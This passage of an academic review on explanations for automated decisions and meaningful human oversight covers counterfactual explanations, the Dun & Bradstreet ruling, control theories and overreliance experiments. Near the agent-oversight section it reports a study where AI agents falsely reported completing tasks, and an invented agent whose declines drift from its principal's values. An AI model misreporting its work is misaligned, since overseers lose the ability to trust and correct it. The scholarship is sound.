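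Vredenburgh has an answer, since her right applies to any opaque institution, including one without computers, such as Kafka's court. It also matters that an affected person can question an official, and that one scoring rule may decide far more cases than one officer. But neither point shows that a machine's explanation has to describe its internal workings, and Zerilli and his colleagues seem right that it doesn't. The kind of reasons people give each other could be enough, provided they are true.

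Two philosophical papers reject the right on broader grounds. In *No right to an explanation*, Brett Karlan and Henrik Kugelberg distinguish several meanings of the phrase and argue that people have no such right in most cases and for most kinds of explanation. In *Explanation and The Right to Explanation*, Taylor (2023) argues that the explanations people want are difficult and perhaps impossible to extract from automated systems, and proposes judging those systems by their outcomes. Overall outcomes can reveal bias, but they can't tell an applicant whether her own file was wrong.

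### How the counterfactual method works

Wachter and colleagues agreed that explaining the inside of a large model to a layperson was impossible or nearly so. They proposed giving the applicant a statement about her own data instead. In their example, the bank refused a loan because the applicant earned £30,000 and would have granted it if she had earned £45,000.

The idea came from the theory of knowledge. Some philosophers hold that a person knows something only if she would not have believed it had it been false. Wachter and colleagues adapted this test to explain beliefs, so that a fact explains why someone holds a belief if she would not hold it were the fact untrue. Such an explanation can be correct even when the belief is unreasonable. If a woman trusts a man only because he is a Capricorn, it is correct to say that she wouldn't trust him if he were not. In the same way, a counterfactual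 can accurately describe how a model behaves even when the model is inaccurate.

The calculation turns training around. Instead of adjusting the model's internal numbers to fit past cases, the computer holds those numbers fixed and adjusts one applicant's data until the output changes. Let f be the model, x the applicant's real data, x′ the altered data and y′ the score she needs. The method minimises the following quantity over x′ and maximises it over λ (lambda):

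λ(f(x′) − y′)² + d(x, x′)

The first term grows as the score for the altered data gets further from the required score. The second, d, is the distance between the altered data and the real data. The number λ sets how much the first term counts compared with the second. In practice the computer finds the best x′ for one value of λ, then increases λ and searches again, until the score is close enough to the required one.

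For the distance, Wachter and colleagues suggest adding up the changes in all the features, after dividing each by a measure of how much that feature varies:

d(x, x′) = Σₖ |xₖ − x′ₖ| ÷ MADₖ

Here k runs over the features, and MAD is the median absolute deviation. For income, the MAD is the median of the distances between each person's income and the median income in the data. If the MAD is £8,000, about half the people in the data earn within £8,000 of the median.

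A toy lender shows the formula at work. Its score is income minus twice debt, both in thousands of pounds, and the pass mark is 20. An applicant with an income of 30 and a debt of 10 scores 10, so she fails. Suppose the MAD is 8 for income and 2 for debt. She could pass by changing either one:

| Change | New score | Unscaled distance | Distance divided by MAD |
|---|---|---|---|
| Raise income by 10 | 40 − 20 = 20 | 10 | 1.25 |
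| Cut debt by 5 | 30 − 10 = 20 | 5 | 2.5 |

Scaling changes the nearest counterfactual from one that cuts her debt to one that raises her income, because incomes vary so much among applicants that a difference of £10,000 is not unusual.

The result also depends on λ. When λ is 0.01, the penalty for missing the target is so small that the best x′ raises her income only to 33.75, which gives a score of 13.75. The score reaches 19.4 when λ is 0.1 and 19.9 when λ is 1.

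Adding up absolute changes also has the advantage that it tends to leave most features unchanged. If the lender squared the unscaled changes before adding them, the nearest passing point would require both raising income by 2 and cutting debt by 4. Two changes are manageable, but with forty features the letter would recommend forty small adjustments.

### The law-school example

Wachter and colleagues tried the method on a small neural network they had trained to predict law students' first-year grades from their race, earlier grade average and entrance-exam score. Even this network had 941 weights. For each of five students, they asked what would have to be different for the predicted grade to be exactly average.

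Their first attempt used ordinary squared distance, and some of the answers were nonsense. The data recorded race as 0 for white and 1 for black, but the method produced values such as 0.3 and −1.0. When the researchers forced race to be 0 or 1, the method answered that one white student with a grade average of 2.7 should have had 8.4. Grade averages span a much narrower range than exam scores, so even a large change in grade average added relatively little to the distance.

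Scaling by the MAD removed the impossible grades. The same white student would now have received an average prediction with an exam score of 34.9 instead of 18.3. For both black students, however, the nearest counterfactual changed race as well as the exam score. One of them would have reached the average by being white and scoring 33.5 instead of 28.

The network's predictions therefore depended on race. This was expected, because earlier researchers had used these data precisely because models trained on them show bias against black people. But here the dependence appeared in a sentence that any student could read, and nobody had to interpret the 941 weights to find it. Wachter and colleagues note that this alone does not prove unlawful discrimination, since the dependence may be legally justified.

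They also warn that a counterfactual that leaves race unchanged does not prove race was irrelevant. In their own example, the counterfactuals for the three white students never mentioned race, although the same network produced them. A bank could truthfully send thousands of letters with no mention of race while race affected every score. Wachter and colleagues think large-scale statistical analysis is a better way to find systematic bias than explanations of single decisions.

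### Choosing the nearest change

The toy lender's applicant would not learn from a refusal letter that someone had chosen a distance measure. She would read that she needed another £10,000 of income, and might never learn that paying off £5,000 of debt would have worked just as well. Wachter and colleagues call their distance measure a sensible first choice that others should refine for each task, and they say it will often be better to give people several different counterfactuals. The computer can produce these by starting its search from different points, but somebody still has to decide which ones to include in the letter.

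The choice affects whether she can contest the decision. Suppose the lender has recorded her debt as 10 when it is 5, and she would pass with the correct figure. But the letter is about her income, which the lender has right, so she checks it, finds no mistake and gives up. Wachter and colleagues present the method partly as a guide to which data a person should check for errors, but here it would lead her to check the wrong entry.

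Some counterfactuals involve changes that a person cannot make, such as becoming younger or white. In another of their examples, a model estimates the risk of diabetes among women of Pima heritage, and the counterfactual for one woman gives a different level of insulin in her blood two hours into a test. She cannot simply decide to have that level, so the counterfactual isn't advice, though it may help a doctor.

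### Algorithmic recourse

*Algorithmic recourse* is a person's ability to turn a model's unfavourable decision into a favourable one through actions she can actually take. It corresponds to the third aim of Wachter and colleagues and requires more than the first two. An explanation of a past decision only has to be right about the data the bank had, but recourse must still work when she returns with new data.

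The original method treats features as independent, so it can raise an applicant's income and leave everything else unchanged. In real life she might get the extra income by changing jobs, and the bank in the running example marks people down for a short time in a job. Wachter and colleagues deliberately left out these side effects, arguing that accurate causal models are very hard to build and aren't needed to check data for errors. That is a fair defence if the explanation is used to contest a decision, but a poor one if it is used to give advice. Later work on recourse, which Günther and colleagues review, tries to take these side effects into account.

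Günther and colleagues describe a more surprising way for the advice to fail. A 32-year-old who earns $50,000 and has $4,000 in her account learns that she would get a loan if she had $14,000. She plans to save $5,000 a year and reapply at 34, assuming that a balance above $14,000 would also be enough and that the advice will still hold when she is two years older. A complex model can violate either of these seemingly obvious assumptions. Its boundary between approval and refusal may be so jagged that a slightly larger balance or the two-year increase in age leads to another refusal. The counterfactual was correct, but it described a single point, and she has no way of knowing how the model treats nearby cases.

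Their remedy is an "explanation card" that states how far the advice extends. They made one for a simple model trained on German credit records. It advises an applicant without savings to save 100 Deutschmarks. The advice still holds if she saves more, as long as she does not open a checking account. The card also warns that a change in her job or number of dependants could change the result. The lender, which has the model, therefore does the interpreting instead of the applicant. But the card describes only the present model. If the lender retrains it or lowers its limit before she reapplies, following the advice may no longer get her the loan unless the lender has promised to honour it.

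### The Dun & Bradstreet ruling

In Austria, a mobile phone company refused a customer a €10-a-month contract after an automated assessment by the credit agency Dun & Bradstreet found her not creditworthy. The agency then sent her information suggesting that her credit was very good. It said it had given certain social and demographic data about her "equal weighting" and claimed that any further explanation was a trade secret.

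The case went to the Court of Justice of the European Union, which held in *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (27 February 2025) that the GDPR entitles such a person to an explanation, in a form she can understand, of the procedure and principles actually applied to her data. Its main reason was that people could not effectively contest an automated decision without knowing the reasons for it, which is close to Vredenburgh's argument about accountability. The Court ruled out complicated formulas and step-by-step technical descriptions as explanations. A company that claims trade secrecy must show the disputed information to a regulator or a court, which then decides how much the person may see.

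*Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) treats the judgment as having settled the 2017 dispute, although *Against Explainable Artificial Intelligence In Law* (2026) still describes scholars as divided. The judgment refers to "a genuine right to an explanation", which makes it hard to argue that none exists. The right covers decisions based solely on automated processing. But the Court had ruled in 2023 that an agency's credit score can itself be such a decision if the lender draws strongly on it. The right may therefore still apply when a bank buys its scores from an agency and a loan officer signs the refusal.

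In one paragraph of the judgment, the Court describes an explanation that resembles the counterfactual method. For credit profiles, the Austrian court could find it sufficient to tell the customer how far "a variation in the personal data" would have led to a different result. The Court's press release, *Automated credit assessment* (2025), more loosely states that this "could in particular be appropriate", and neither text makes counterfactuals compulsory.

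There is no documented link between that paragraph and the 2017 paper. The paragraph cites no source, and the judgment never mentions Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell. A citation would most likely appear in the opinion of the Advocate General, who advises the Court before it rules. In his opinion in *Dun & Bradstreet Austria*, Richard de la Tour (2024) lists nine publications on the right to explanation in a single footnote. They include the earlier article in which Wachter, Mittelstadt and Floridi denied that the right existed, but not the paper on counterfactuals. His own proposal also differed, since he wanted the customer to learn the method, the criteria and their weighting in enough detail to check that they fitted the result. The judges may have known the counterfactual literature, but the published documents show only that the paragraph resembles the paper.

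Lawyers have nevertheless read the paragraph as a reference to counterfactuals. One example is the law-firm blog Data Protection Report, which adds that it remains unclear what a company must provide when even its developers do not fully understand the model. Langenbucher and Bauer, in *Explaining Credit Scores*, also think the Court had counterfactual explanations in mind, but they worry about who will produce them. Only the agency has the model needed to compute the counterfactuals, and it can pick those that make its decisions look best. The toy lender could do that just by choosing between two distances, and both letters would be true. Langenbucher and Bauer would have a neutral body, probably a public one, inspect the model and issue explanations in a standard form.

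## Philosophical accounts of meaningful human oversight

Even a neutral body could explain a refusal only after the bank had made it. The loan officer is supposed to catch a bad refusal before it goes out, and several philosophers have tried to work out what he would need in order to do more than sign off on decisions. Many of them start from "meaningful human control", a phrase that campaigners coined for autonomous weapons.

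### Control over weapons

In 2011 the British defence ministry wrote that letting an unmanned aircraft fire on the strength of its own sensors would be "only a small technical step" and could be entirely legal. In March 2013 a defence minister told Parliament that "the operation of weapons systems will always be under human control". *Killer Robots* (2013), a paper by the British campaign group Article 36, objected that someone always sets some limits to a weapon's mission, so a promise of "human control" excludes almost nothing. The group called for *meaningful* human control over each attack. The operator would have to know why the computer had suggested a target and what the attack would do, and would have to start the attack personally. The people who assessed the information and carried out the attack would be accountable for the result.

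*The Weaponization of Increasingly Autonomous Technologies* (2014), published by the United Nations' disarmament research institute, UNIDIR, credits the advocacy group Article 36 with the phrase "meaningful human control". It reports that many states welcomed the phrase at a meeting in May 2014, though they did not all mean the same thing by it. Some people thought that a person must make every decision to attack. Others thought that people could exercise control through design, by building a weapon that behaves reliably and predictably. Strict definitions also excluded more weapons than their supporters may have wanted. The analyst Paul Scharre noted that many existing, uncontroversial weapons failed one proposed set of minimum standards.

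Roff and Moyes (2016), in *Meaningful Human Control, Artificial Intelligence and Autonomous Weapons*, argued that a person who presses a "fire" button because a computer indicates that he should, "without cognitive clarity or awareness", does not exercise substantive control. A loan officer who signs because the screen shows 31% is in much the same position.

### Tracking and tracing

*Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems* (Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven, 2018) pointed out that none of this amounted to a theory of control. The two philosophers, both at Delft University of Technology, found one in the debate on free will. John Martin Fischer and Mark Ravizza had argued in 1998 that people are morally responsible for an action if they have "guidance control" over it, and that guidance control has two parts.

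The first part is that the process leading to the action must be responsive to reasons. If there were a strong reason to act differently, the person would in a good range of cases recognise it and act on it. A man with a severe fear of open spaces fails this test if he sees someone in the street who needs help and agrees that he should go, but still cannot leave the house. The second part is that the process must be the person's own, which excludes brainwashing and manipulation. The person must see that their choices affect others, who may fairly hold them to account. Someone who settles an important matter by tossing a coin has chosen that method and is still responsible for the result.

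Fischer and Ravizza were thinking of a process inside one person's head. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven allow the process to include machines and several people, and they turn each part of guidance control into a condition of meaningful human control.

*Tracking* replaces responsiveness to reasons. It requires the whole system, including the people who operate it, to respond to the relevant moral reasons of the relevant people and to the relevant facts. The test is whether the system would have behaved differently if those reasons or facts had been different. It comes from Robert Nozick's theory of knowledge and resembles the test that Wachter and colleagues adapted for counterfactual explanations. An image classifier that separates wolves from huskies can classify every trial image correctly and still fail this test. One such classifier had learned to detect snow, because most of the wolf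 photographs had snow in them, so it would have labelled a husky in the snow as a wolf.

*Tracing* replaces ownership. Philosophers already used the word for cases such as the drunk driver, who cannot control the car at the moment of the crash but is responsible because he chose to drink. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven trace responsibility between people as well as back in time. At least one person among those who design or use the system must be in a position to understand both what it can do and that others may legitimately hold him responsible for it. This requirement is not met if programmers know a weapon's limits but leave responsibility to the commanders, and the commanders accept responsibility but overestimate what the weapon can do.

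On this account a person can be in control without approving each action, so Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven reject the view that someone must decide on every attack shortly before it happens. They doubt, however, that present weapons or commanders meet their conditions. They also accept that control does not make a system good. A commander who knowingly uses an indiscriminate weapon for an unlawful attack is guilty because he has meaningful control over the weapon.

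The theory's weak point is that the word "relevant" leaves open whose reasons a system must track, so two people can apply the test to the same bank and reach different conclusions.

### Four conditions for one overseer

Tracking and tracing describe a whole system. Sterz, Hermanns and colleagues (2024), in *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight*, ask instead what the individual overseer needs. They come from computer science, psychology, law and philosophy, and they begin with the purpose of oversight, which they take to be reducing risk. A person can reliably avert a risk, they argue, under four conditions:

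- **Causal power:** some action open to her would make a real difference to the system or its effects. A broken stop button gives her none.
- **Epistemic access:** she knows enough about the situation to see the risk and to know which action would reduce it. Explanations of the system's output can help here, though she also needs to understand the inputs.
- **Self-control:** she can decide on that action and carry it through, which she may be unable to do if she is exhausted or if the work is so dull that anyone's mind would wander.
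- **Fitting intentions:** she wants to reduce the risk, while giving proper weight to other people's interests.

On most philosophical accounts, the first three conditions are also what make someone morally responsible for an outcome: a causal connection to it, knowledge, and a certain autonomy. Sterz and colleagues therefore summarize effectiveness as moral responsibility plus fitting intentions. Responsibility isn't enough, because a saboteur is responsible too. They imagine a racist who oversees a university's admissions software and overrides it whenever it ranks people of colour highly. He has the power, knowledge and self-control, and is fully responsible for what he does, but he increases the risk.

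In practice, the formula means that an organisation cannot fairly hold an overseer responsible for an error if it has not given her the means to prevent it. But the formula seems to excuse some people too easily. An officer who never bothers to read the manual lacks epistemic access, so by the formula he is not responsible for the mistakes that follow, though most people would say he is. The drunk-driver argument resolves this, because he was responsible earlier for choosing to stay ignorant. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven account for such cases by requiring only that someone be *in a position* to understand.

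Sterz and colleagues deliberately leave their conditions for human oversight vague, because overseeing a factory robot requires different amounts of knowledge and power than overseeing an admissions tool. They do not say how much is enough in a given case.

### Ninety seconds per case

Suppose the bank requires its loan officer to review 300 files in a seven-and-a-half-hour day, which leaves 90 seconds for each. One file belongs to the woman whose estimated risk is 31%. She missed her payment because the bank's direct-debit system failed that month. A note in her account history records the failure, but reading the history takes twelve minutes.

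Epistemic access is the first thing missing, because the officer sees a score and two reasons, and nothing on the screen suggests that one of the reasons is false. If he read every applicant's history, he would finish fewer than 40 files a day.

He does seem to have causal power, since he can click "override" on any file. Sterz and colleagues distinguish options that only appear to make a difference from options that are real but unattractive, and his is real. But suppose that each override requires a ten-minute written report, and that he would disagree with the system about 26 applicants in every 100, as in the earlier example of two imperfect judges. He would have to write 78 reports a day, which would take thirteen hours. He could therefore correct any single file, but he would not have time to correct all the files he thinks need it.

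The officer's self-control is also doubtful by mid-afternoon, since an ordinary person might be unable to keep concentrating through 300 similar files. Later experiments bear on how far attention lapses in such work, but the philosophical point depends only on the possibility that it does. His intentions suffer too, because meeting his quota conflicts with reviewing files fairly. He may sincerely want to treat applicants fairly and still come to see a doubtful file as a threat to his quota. Sterz and colleagues describe the same conflict in a manager who must both hire the best candidates and guard against unfair hiring. They add that having to justify an override can make people more careful but can also deter them from overriding when they should.

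Tracking fails too, at least if the bank's relevant reasons include not penalising people for its own errors, because the bank would have sent the same refusal if the note had recorded that the woman simply forgot to pay. But if the relevant reasons are the managers' wishes to keep losses low and process files quickly, the bank tracks them very well. The arrangement therefore fails the test only once someone has argued that the applicant's interests count.

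Tracing fails here as it did for the programmers and commanders. The developers know that the model doesn't check the payment record but assume that an officer does, while the officer, who knows that the signature is his, assumes that the developers' data are clean. The manager who set the quota may understand neither the model nor her own role in the decision, but she is probably the best person to hold responsible, because she could have asked how long a proper check takes. The officer isn't wholly excused. Van den Hoven argued in earlier work that a pilot should check, before taking over a cockpit, whether it will let him do his duty, and that designers should make such a check possible. An officer who sees that 90 seconds is too short and never mentions it has failed in that prior duty, if he could have spoken up without losing his job.

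Training would not help this officer much, and a better explanation would help only if it revealed the false entry. Giving the officer more time per file would improve nearly every condition.

### Individual justice

*Human Judgment in Algorithmic Loops* (2022), by the Oxford researcher Reuben Binns, gives a reason for keeping the loan officer other than catching errors. The reason is individual justice, by which Binns means deciding each case on its own merits and not by generalising from other cases. A statistical model can only generalise, because it bases its prediction for an applicant on what happened to past borrowers who resemble her in the recorded respects.

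The bank's records might be correct, and the woman might have missed the payment because she was in intensive care, which the form has no field for. The score of 31% may be accurate for people with her recorded history, and she may still have a fair complaint that nobody considered her own case. Adding a field for hospital stays would help the next patient but not an applicant whose employer went bankrupt owing her two months' wages. A person can recognise that a fact matters even if nobody listed it in advance.

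Sterz and colleagues collect some similar hopes from earlier work, including that people judge single or unusual cases better than machines do. That is a factual claim and needs evidence. The argument from individual justice depends on it less, because the bank might owe an applicant a hearing even if hearings did not make its predictions more accurate.

Discretion can lead to inconsistent decisions, since one officer may accept the story about the hospital and another reject it. It also lets prejudice in and favours articulate applicants over shy ones. Officers generalise too, often from a handful of borrowers they remember. The argument for discretion supports giving someone the time and authority to hear what the form leaves out. It does not support a 90-second glance at the score, because the officer then sees only what the model has already counted.

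### The moral crumple zone

If the wrongly refused applicant complains, the bank can say that a trained member of staff reviewed her case, and name him. The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish (2019), in *Moral Crumple Zones*, compares a person in this position to the part of a car built to collapse in a crash to protect the driver. In a moral crumple zone, the nearest human operator takes the blame for a system he had little control over, which protects the technology's reputation.

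One of her cases is Air France Flight 447, which was crossing the Atlantic from Rio de Janeiro in June 2009 when ice blocked the sensors that measure airspeed. The autopilot could not work without that reading, and control passed to two fairly junior pilots who had spent most of their flying hours in highly automated Airbus aircraft. One of them pulled the nose up, causing a stall, a loss of lift that pilots correct by lowering the nose. The controls gave neither pilot any physical sign of what the other was doing. Once the nose was high enough, the computer treated the reading as invalid and the stall warning stopped. Whenever a pilot correctly lowered the nose, the warning started again. The aircraft hit the sea four minutes and twenty seconds after the sensors froze, and all 228 people on board died.

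The French investigators listed the aircraft's feedback to the crew and the crew's training among the causes. Elish found that American news reports concentrated on the pilots' confusion and mentioned only much later that Airbus had already begun replacing sensors of that type. The rules for certifying autopilots also place the blame on the pilot when a handover goes wrong, because an autopilot counts as working correctly if it gives the pilot the specified time to take over.

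The pilots made a fatal mistake and had the causal power to undo it for much of the descent, but they lacked epistemic access, partly because of the cockpit. Elish does not claim that operators always take the blame. She discusses the Therac-25, a radiation-therapy machine whose overdoses the press attributed to the computer, and suggests that crumple zones form mainly in the first days after a well-publicised accident, before anyone has investigated. She closely reads a few famous accidents and their press coverage, a method that can show how the pattern arises but not how common it is.

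In May 2026 the Paris Court of Appeal convicted Air France and Airbus of manslaughter over the crash of Flight 447 and held them "solely and entirely responsible", according to Daily Sabah's *Air France, Airbus found guilty of manslaughter in 2009 crash*. Both companies had blamed pilot error, and a lower court had acquitted them in 2023. Newsday (2026) reported that they would appeal. It took almost seventeen years to reach this verdict on a crash that killed 228 people, and a wrongly refused loan is unlikely to receive an official inquiry.

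### A gap in responsibility, or too much of it

Elish worries that the wrong person will be blamed, while other writers worry that there will be no one to blame. The philosopher Andreas Matthias described this "responsibility gap" in 2004, and *Reasons for Meaningful Human Control* (Veluwenkamp, 2022) defines such gaps as situations in which no moral agent is responsible. The argument is that people are responsible only for what they can control and foresee. A learning system may do things that neither its makers nor its users could control or foresee, so nobody is responsible if those things cause harm.

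Maximilian Kiener, a philosopher in Hamburg, reached the opposite conclusion in *AI and Responsibility: No Gap, but Abundance* (2025). He thinks many people are responsible for such a harm, and that the difficulty is what to do about so many. *Anticipatory Human Oversight of Agentic AI* (Baum, Kiener and colleagues, 2026) sets out the reasoning behind this view, which depends on a distinction between being blameworthy and being answerable. Someone who is answerable owes certain people an account of what happened. The account may be a justification, an excuse or an apology, and blame becomes appropriate only if it fails.

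Suppose the bank has tested its model thoroughly and gives its officer an hour per file. It still refuses a reliable applicant, because an outside agency has merged her record with that of a woman with the same name and birthday. Nobody at the bank could have foreseen this error. The philosopher David Shoemaker would say that nobody at the bank is answerable, because nobody had an opportunity to respond to the reason against refusing her. Kiener replies that an earlier opportunity is enough. The bank had earlier chances to take precautions against errors of this type, and its role as a lender obliged it to take them. It therefore owes the applicant an answer even if it did everything right. Kiener calls this strict answerability, by analogy with legal offences that require no proof of fault.

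The agency also owes her an answer, and this doesn't reduce the bank's duty to give one. As Baum and colleagues put it, responsibility "is not a pie", so two parties can each be fully answerable for the same harm.

Someone who believes in the responsibility gap could reply that Kiener has changed the subject. The original worry was about blame and punishment, and an applicant who receives two explanations may still find that nobody was at fault and nobody will compensate them. Baum and colleagues accept that compensation is a separate question. Their view still establishes that an organisation cannot refuse to explain itself just because it did not expect what its software did.

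The argument for strict answerability rests on a person having had a real chance to take precautions, so it would not justify a bank in rebuilding the moral crumple zone by writing "responsible for all refusals" into the officer's contract. An officer who had no say over the model, the data or the quota had very little opportunity to take precautions, while the managers had a great deal.

### Overseeing AI agents in advance

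An AI agent pursues a goal through many steps of its own choosing, such as sending messages, using other software and making bookings. Baum and colleagues imagine one that handles dozens of items of correspondence an hour for a scientist who leads a research group. She might as well do the work herself if she approves each item, but if she looks only at monthly totals, she will learn of some harms too late.

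Checking actions one at a time would miss some failures. For example, over one week the agent declines several meetings, each for a sensible reason, such as a taken slot or short notice. Most of the declined requests are from students seeking supervision, because students tend to ask late. The scientist regards looking after her students as one of her main duties and would never have agreed to this pattern, but she could not have seen it from any single refusal.

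Baum and colleagues analyse the example using the distinction between proximal and distal reasons, which Giulio Mecacci and Santoni de Sio added to the tracking condition. Proximal reasons are close to a particular action, such as a reason to brake now. Distal reasons are the plans and values behind many actions, such as wanting to arrive safely rather than quickly. A self-driving car can respond perfectly to proximal reasons but fail to respond to distal ones. On this view, an agent's overseer should concentrate on distal reasons and state them before the agent starts.

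She does this in a document they call a normative agenda. It lists what the agent is to achieve, what it may and may not do, which considerations should guide it when no rule applies, and when it must stop and ask her. Afterwards she reads the record for patterns, finds the missing line about students, adds it, and runs the agent again. This resembles how a manager delegates to an employee, but an employee picks up much of what matters from colleagues, and the manager can ask whether he sees why a task is important. She cannot rely on either with an agent, so she has to write down things she has never needed to put into words.

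Baum and colleagues cite a consensus paper from a 2025 research seminar at Schloss Dagstuhl in Germany that supports the idea. It accepts that monitoring highly autonomous systems in real time may be infeasible and names guardrails set before deployment as a research frontier. The argument also bears on the dispute about weapons. Article 36 held that control stops being meaningful once a weapon carries out several attacks that each need their own timely consideration. Baum and colleagues would say that a person can control many actions through one set of instructions. Both could be right, because control in advance works best where the overseer can correct mistakes and learn from them. A badly handled meeting request can be fixed the following week, but an attack can't be undone.

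Baum and colleagues acknowledge the most obvious danger, that agendas and inspection records could satisfy a regulator while nobody reads them. They claim only that their conditions make such empty compliance easier to identify. The scientist could also face a version of the officer's problem with time. At 40 items an hour, the agent produces 320 records in an eight-hour day, and she needs software to find the patterns. She then depends on that software as the officer depends on the score. So far the proposal is a philosophical argument about an invented secretary, and it doesn't show that busy people can write adequate agendas or keep them up to date.

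The account by Baum and colleagues also assumes that the records are true. They cite a study by Shapira and colleagues, who attacked working agents to find their weaknesses and catalogued eleven kinds of failure. In some cases an agent reported completing a task when the computer's state showed that it had not. Baum and colleagues still keep their conditions. They argue that if nobody can yet build a high-risk agent that follows its agenda and leaves a record a person can check, organisations should wait before deploying one.

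## Experiments on whether explanations improve decisions

Sterz and colleagues hoped that explanations would help an overseer see risks and act on them. Psychologists and computer scientists have tested whether explanations help by having people make decisions with AI advice, explaining the advice to only some of them, and comparing how well each group decides.

### Decide, see the advice, decide again

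In the standard experiment, a participant answers a question alone, sees the AI's answer, and then answers again. The researchers randomly choose who also sees an explanation, so a difference between the groups that is too large to be due to chance comes from the explanation.

Schemmer, Kühl and colleagues (2023), in *Appropriate Reliance on AI Advice*, took this design from older research on human advisers. They argue that researchers need the first answer. If the system recommends a refusal and the loan officer refuses, nobody can tell whether he relied on the system or would have refused anyway. They therefore set aside the cases in which the person and the AI agree from the start, and calculate two rates from the rest. *How Performance Pressure Influences AI-Assisted Decision Making* (2024) restates the formulas, which in words are:

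Relative AI reliance = wrong first answers that the person corrects after right advice ÷ all wrong first answers that met right advice

Relative self-reliance = right first answers that the person keeps despite wrong advice ÷ all right first answers that met wrong advice

In the earlier example of the bank's officer and its system, the two disagree about 26 applicants in every 100, with the system right about 18 and the officer about 8. They are both right about another 72. Suppose that the officer sees the score alone for one batch of 100 files, and the score with an explanation for another:

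| | Score alone | Score and explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong first answers he corrects (of 18) | 12 | 15 |
| Right first answers he keeps (of 8) | 6 | 4 |
| Relative AI reliance | 67% | 83% |
| Relative self-reliance | 75% | 50% |
| Right final decisions (of 100) | 90 | 91 |

With the explanation, the officer makes one more right decision but becomes worse at telling good advice from bad. This shows in the sum of two rates, how often he accepts right advice and how often he rejects wrong advice. The sum would be 100% for an officer who always gave way (100% and 0%), never did (0% and 100%) or tossed a coin (about 50% on each), because none of these methods distinguishes right advice from wrong. This officer's sum falls from 142% to 133%. His accuracy rises only because he gives way more often to a system that is usually right.

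In a study with 200 participants, Schemmer and colleagues tested explanations that showed which features mattered most. According to *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (Mishra, Holstein and colleagues, 2026), people used right advice more and resisted wrong advice no less. That would be an improvement, but other explanations have involved a trade-off. *Evaluating the Influences of Explanation Style on Human-AI Reliance* (2024) compared feature weights with examples of similar cases. Examples raised relative AI reliance by between 0.3% and 32.9% compared with feature weights, but lowered relative self-reliance by between 1.0% and 24.6% compared with no explanation.

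### A readable model and an odd apartment

Some of the earliest large experiments tested inherently simple models, which many people prefer to post-hoc explanations. Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues (2018), in *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability*, asked 3,800 paid online participants across four experiments to predict the selling prices of New York apartments with a model's help. Everyone saw the same apartments and predicted prices. The conditions differed only in whether the model used two features or eight, and whether participants saw its full calculation or just the result. The two-feature version with its calculation shown closely resembled a credit scorecard.

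In the first experiment, with 1,250 people, those who saw the simple sum were best at guessing what the model would predict. But they did not follow its predictions any more closely than people who saw only the results of the eight-feature model, even though participants would on average have done better on ordinary apartments by copying the model.

The researchers also included an apartment with one bedroom and three bathrooms. The model added $350,000 for every bathroom, so it priced this apartment far too high. People who could see that $350,000 in the model's sum corrected the price less than people who could not see the sum. A second experiment with 750 new participants and prices closer to the American average gave the same result.

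The other two experiments suggest that this happened because the numbers distracted people from the bathrooms. In the third, participants estimated every price themselves before they learned that there was a model, and those who then saw the sum corrected the model's mistakes better than their counterparts in the earlier experiments. In the fourth, some participants saw a note pointing out that the apartment was unusual, and the harm from showing the sum essentially disappeared. Participants who saw all eight features and their weights made the largest errors on ordinary apartments too.

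This result complicates the argument that a bank should use scorecards because officers can follow them. An officer may understand exactly how the score is added up and still miss an unusual fact in the file. The third experiment also raises a problem for the standard design. Asking people to commit to an answer first may itself make them more careful, so experiments that do this may overstate how well officers decide in any workplace where they see the score first.

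### When checking is cheap

Gagan Bansal and colleagues tested in *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?* (2021) whether explanations help people and AI do better together than either does alone. Participants judged whether reviews of beer and books were positive, and answered questions from the LSAT, the American law-school entrance test. The AI was about as accurate as the participants, so each had a chance to correct the other's errors. The AI's advice improved people's performance, but adding explanations did not improve it further. According to Mishra and colleagues, explanations made people accept the advice whether it was right or wrong. Schemmer and colleagues list one exception, a version that adapted the explanation to the AI's confidence.

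An explanation can fail to improve a decision because it contains nothing new. *Explanations are a Means to an End* (2025) reanalysed an experiment on judging the sentiment of texts and found that the explanations gave people very little information about the right answer beyond what they already had. Someone who has read a review doesn't learn much from seeing the word "delicious" highlighted, just as a loan officer who has read an application doesn't learn much from an explanation that cites a recent missed payment. In a second experiment, on spotting deceptive texts, all three kinds of explanation reliably helped, and people are less likely to know what to look for in that task.

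*Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making* (2023), by Helena Vasconcelos and colleagues, argues that people weigh the effort of checking an AI's answer against what they gain by it. Many researchers had instead attributed overreliance to a bias that people can hardly avoid. In five studies, 731 participants looked for the way out of a maze with advice from a simulated AI. Explanations reduced overreliance when the maze was hard and the explanation made the answer easy to check. They made little difference when the maze was easy enough to solve without them, or when the explanation was itself hard to follow. Paying more for right answers also made people less likely to accept the AI's wrong ones.

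A maze is an unusually favourable case, because anyone can trace a proposed route and see whether it hits a wall. *In Search of Verifiability* (2023) argues that explanations, including the common kind that gives weights for features, seldom help people outperform the AI because they seldom let people verify its answer. A list of weights cannot prove that an applicant will default, but an explanation could make it easier to check the facts behind the score. A link from "recent missed payment" to the note about the failed direct debit might have saved the officer from reading the whole account history.

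### What the meta-analyses found

A meta-analysis pools the results of many experiments. The best-known one on this subject is *When combinations of humans and AI are useful* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024). It covers 370 results from 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023, all of which measured people alone, AI alone and the two together. It expresses each difference as Hedges' g, which is roughly the gap between two average scores divided by how widely individual scores vary. If scores typically vary by 10 points, a g of 0.5 is a gap of 5 points.

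Vaccaro and colleagues found that people with AI did better than people alone (g = 0.64), but worse than whichever of the two was better alone (g = −0.23). The combination did worse than the AI alone when the AI was the more accurate of the two (g = −0.54), and better than either alone when people were more accurate (g = 0.46). In one experiment, people identified birds correctly 81% of the time, the AI 73%, and the two together 90%. In another, on detecting fake hotel reviews, people were right 55% of the time, the AI 73%, and the two together 69%. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are good at a task are also good at knowing when to trust their own judgement. If so, an officer who is right 80% of the time will probably reduce the accuracy of a system that is right 90% of the time.

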